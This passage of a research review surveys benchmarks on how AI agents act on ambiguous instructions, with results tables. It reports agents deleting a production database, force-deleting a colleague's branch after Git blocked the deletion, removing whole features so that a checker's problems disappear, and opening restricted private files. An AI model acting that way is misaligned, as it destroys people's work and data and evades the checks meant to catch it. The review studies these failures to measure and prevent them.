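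Real conversation logs would be harder to learn from than the experiment suggests. The researchers could simulate every type of reply to the same request, but a log contains only the reply the chatbot gave. If the chatbot rarely asked questions, the log will have few examples of how users react to them. The simulated users also answered every question truthfully and never quit the conversation. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people responded to clarifying questions from search engines, and suggest that future work test whether chatbot users are as patient.

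## Agents that act on incomplete instructions

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user can reject the answer, but an agent that misreads one may have changed files or live services before the user sees anything. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where the user meant an agent to work only in a test environment. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

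Agents also have an advantage over chatbots because they can inspect their surroundings for evidence of what the user meant. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025), a set of instructions for a kitchen robot, therefore defines ambiguity relative to a scene. "Pick up the cup" is clear if there is one cup and may be ambiguous if there are several. Even then, the researchers want the robot to ask only about some choices. It should ask whether the user prefers the glass or the ceramic mug, but work out for itself that a toaster is for toasting bread.

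An agent's environment can also allow a shortcut that fits the wording of the request. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix any problems that a proposed code change introduced. In 44 of 125 runs, the model Fable got rid of the problem by removing the whole new feature. Nobody had written that the feature should be kept. When an automatic checker reported removed features to the agents, Fable's removals fell to zero, Sonnet's from 31 to 2 and Haiku's from 13 to 7.

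### Wrong targets and excessive actions

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure such errors in system administration. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For each family, the researchers wrote one explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it. These 32 prompts combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four about its target, and two levels of potential damage. The full benchmark has 2,208 prompts. The computer system and the correct action stay the same within a family.

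The agents ran without asking permission for each command, and a program then compared the system before and after each run. A run counts as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It counts as "wrong target" if the agent changed anything other than the intended object. It counts as "overscope" if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, which can happen even when the agent acts on the right object.

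#### One task from instruction to wrong action

One family of instructions concerns stale branches, separate lines of work in a code repository that nobody needs any more. The explicit instruction names the branch, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several branches.

Suppose a repository has three branches. The user wants to delete `login-test`, which they have finished with, but still needs `search-test`, and a colleague owns `payments-draft`. The user tells the agent to "delete the old one". The agent lists the branches by date, finds that `payments-draft` is the oldest, and tries to delete it. Git, the program that manages the repository, blocks the deletion because the branch contains work that nobody has merged into the main code. The agent then repeats the command with the option that forces deletion, which deletes the colleague's branch.

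The dates told the agent which branch was oldest, but the user may have meant "old" in the sense of "finished". Git's refusal was a second piece of evidence, since a stale branch is less likely to contain unmerged work. Under the benchmark's definitions, the possible actions would score as follows:

| Action | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `login-test` normally | no | no |
| Force-delete `login-test` when the normal command would work | no | yes |
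| Delete `search-test` normally | yes | no |
| Force-delete `payments-draft` | yes | yes |

#### Results

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. The table shows percentages of all runs. Some runs count as both wrong target and overscope, so those two percentages add up to more than the share of runs with an error.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope | Asked the user |
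|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 |

At least one of the two errors occurred in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted. These rates depend on the mix of prompts, three-quarters of which don't fully specify the target.

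The clarity of the target mattered most. Among runs in which agents acted, 68% were safe successes when the target was described most clearly, compared with 9% when it was described most vaguely. The low figure is partly to be expected, because an agent that picks one of several matching objects will often be wrong however capable it is. The more serious failure is that agents still acted in 60% of runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 71% with the clearest. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, reducing safe successes from 51% to 29% of the runs in which agents acted.

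The agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a setting where a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when it described a contained, low-impact setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system to judge the danger would have found the same thing in both cases. Even so, a person told that a mistake would affect production would probably have checked more carefully.

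Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but they did not consistently ask more as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch the user means, whereas a warning about damage doesn't identify a missing fact. An agent could still ask for confirmation.

Overscope errors were most common where a task changed settings that many services share. They occurred in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77% on infrastructure and monitoring. In the other seven areas, where a task usually changed a single object, the rate was between 14% and 38%.

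### What a question gains in a long task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a simulated user who answered questions about the missing information. They started from complete instructions in three existing benchmarks, which cover office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model split each instruction into pieces and estimated how likely the removal of each piece was to cause failure (its criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority of a piece was

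$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

The researchers deleted one or two pieces of the instructions and had agents attempt the shortened task several times. They called an omission outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agents always reached the same successful result. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. This classification measures an omission's practical effect, which depends on the agents tested. A more capable agent might find a missing file name by searching the folders, which would make the same omission benign.

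Pu and colleagues also discarded shortened instructions that were still complete tasks. For example, if the age range is removed from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", an agent can still carry out the request perfectly, but the result will be wrong for the user, and nothing in the prompt will suggest that anything is missing. Excluding such cases probably makes omissions look easier to notice in the benchmark than they really are.

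The next table shows results on the 100 variants that involve online tools. The first three columns give the percentage of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts. The scores on complete instructions are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that several of these models could solve. Gain per question is the improvement in percentage points divided by the total number of questions across all runs.

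| Model | Complete | Shortened | Shortened, with user | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

Every model recovered a good part, but not all, of what it had lost. GPT-5.2 gained as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overall, but less than half as much per question it asked.

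A high gain per question can also mean that an agent asks too rarely. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points on the same tasks, with a gain per question of 0.04. On software repair, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% when a user was available, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%.

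The value of one more question is a better guide than the average value per question. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user and measured partial progress on the tasks. When the prompt described the user as very busy, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With the original prompt it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and with a user who was waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. So the first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 about 0.03. This calculation treats the longer sets of questions as extensions of the shorter ones, which is only roughly true.

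### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of ambiguous or missing information, using seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the others either the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location.

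Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored separately whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it complied with the intended constraints, and a run succeeded only if it did both. Agents that asked a question got no reply, so the researchers estimated how much an answer would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information. All figures in the table are percentages.

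| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

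Gaps in the goal or context mostly stopped agents from finishing. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but they broke a rule every time they finished.

That zero is weak evidence of how careful the agents were. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version prohibits opening certain profiles and validation files, and its tool descriptions include warnings that these expose private data. The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition and the warnings and adds an instruction to use any such material that seems useful, so a conscientious person would break the hidden rule too. The result for ambiguous constraints is more informative, because those prompts still prohibited clearly secret material. The tool descriptions made the restricted files sound necessary, and the agents broke the rules in more than half of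 the runs.

Agents succeeded less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but the estimates reverse that order. This agrees with Pu and colleagues' finding that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. An obvious gap does more harm when an agent gets no answers, but the agent is also more likely to ask about it.

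The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest across the six incomplete versions. The harness also affected results on those versions, as changing it from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other harnesses. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below the Codex harness's, but 6.4 points above it in the estimates, so a benchmark that never answers questions can give a lower score to the harness that handles ambiguity better.

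Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in UnderSpecBench, where Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. They suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, but they did not test that explanation.

### Software issues and hidden tests

Software engineering tasks often start from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores an agent's code with tests the agent cannot see. GPT-4o shortened each issue, and a simulated user had the full text and knew which files needed changing. When the prompt required agents to ask this user questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

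When agents could choose whether to ask questions, most could not tell shortened issues from full ones. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened issues when the prompt neutrally invited it to ask if anything was unclear, and about 18% when the prompt said that questions were critical to success. It rarely asked about full issues with either prompt. With the stronger prompt, Llama asked about 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about any issue, however the prompt was worded.

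#### Tests that accept only one fix

Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that the original issues were complete because OpenAI had checked them. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported vague issues and overly specific tests in the original benchmark, and engineers narrowed 1,699 problems to 500 better ones. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

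In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to show the types declared in code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. For instance, one code change had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them.

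Kobalczyk and colleagues use hidden tests to represent what a user would accept. Here, only some of the solutions that would satisfy a reasonable user pass the tests, and the issue doesn't specify which. A clarifying question would rarely help, since the person who reported the bug probably doesn't care what the function is called.

An agent can pass such a test by luck or by having seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and the software version that introduced it. A high score on these problems may therefore reflect memory more than skill at interpreting requests.

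OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, counting those with overly lenient tests. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. OpenAI's reviewers did not count ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying nearby code, reasoning that a competent programmer would do so.

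These flaws also affect research on ambiguity. In Ambig-SWE, some of the "full" issues were ambiguous, and the simulated user could not supply details that the issue did not contain. LHAW is probably less affected, because it used only SWE-Bench Pro tasks that three models had each solved at least once.

### Ask, look, take a reversible step, or proceed

An agent with an ambiguous instruction can ask the user, look for more evidence, take a step that is easy to undo, or state an assumption and carry on. The repository example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that it has picked the right branch. Deleting the wrong one would lose 200 minutes of work, while asking would take 5 minutes of the user's time. Checking who owns the branches would take 1 minute and raise the agent's confidence to 95%. Archiving the branch instead of deleting it would take 1 minute,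 plus 5 more to reverse if the agent was wrong.

| Choice | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Delete the likeliest branch | 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
| Check, then delete | 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 |
| Ask | 5 |
| Archive the likeliest branch and say which one | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |

Archiving has the lowest expected loss here because a mistake does so little harm, even though the agent is no more certain than before. The calculation assumes that the user reads the agent's report and notices any mistake. Stating the assumption the agent acted on is therefore useful after a reversible step but of little use after a permanent deletion.

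Many actions can't be done in a reversible way, so it makes sense to check what they will affect first. *TAP* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to delete old search indices (stores of searchable data) for three services. The cleanup tool deletes everything that matches a name pattern, and there are no backups. In about 9% of the test cases, the pattern also matches an index of manual corrections that should be kept. The user is unlikely to have thought of that index, so they would probably answer yes to a general question such as "Are you sure?" An agent that first listed the matching names could ask about the one that looked wrong. However, the prompt includes an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible, which discourages this check.

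Agents also ask better questions when they explore their surroundings first. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about four questions on average, only about things they could not find out themselves. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away and obtained only slightly more information. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. But what an agent finds in its surroundings may make one reading of an instruction more plausible without confirming it. In UnderSpecBench, the agents that deleted the wrong things had often inferred a target from local context.

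Questions become less effective when an agent asks too many. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to miss the occasional bad one. This is a reason to save questions for actions that are hard to undo, much as OpenAI's Model Spec advises.

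These benchmarks make it hard to judge how well reversible steps work in practice. UnderSpecBench accepts only one correct action per task, so an agent that archived a branch instead of deleting it might get no credit. It also classes a dry run, in which the agent reports what it would do and stops, as deferring. A list of the branches an agent is about to delete can help the user catch a mistake, but Ji and colleagues describe such endings as silent failures.

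None of the four options protects against a constraint that the user forgot to mention and that nothing in the environment suggests. The agent has no reason to ask about it, and inspecting the environment may itself break the constraint, as it did in AM-Bench. Protection then has to come from outside the model. Ji and colleagues recommend human approval for changes to shared systems, and an operating system that blocks destructive commands or requires outside confirmation, regardless of what the agent has concluded about the user's wishes.
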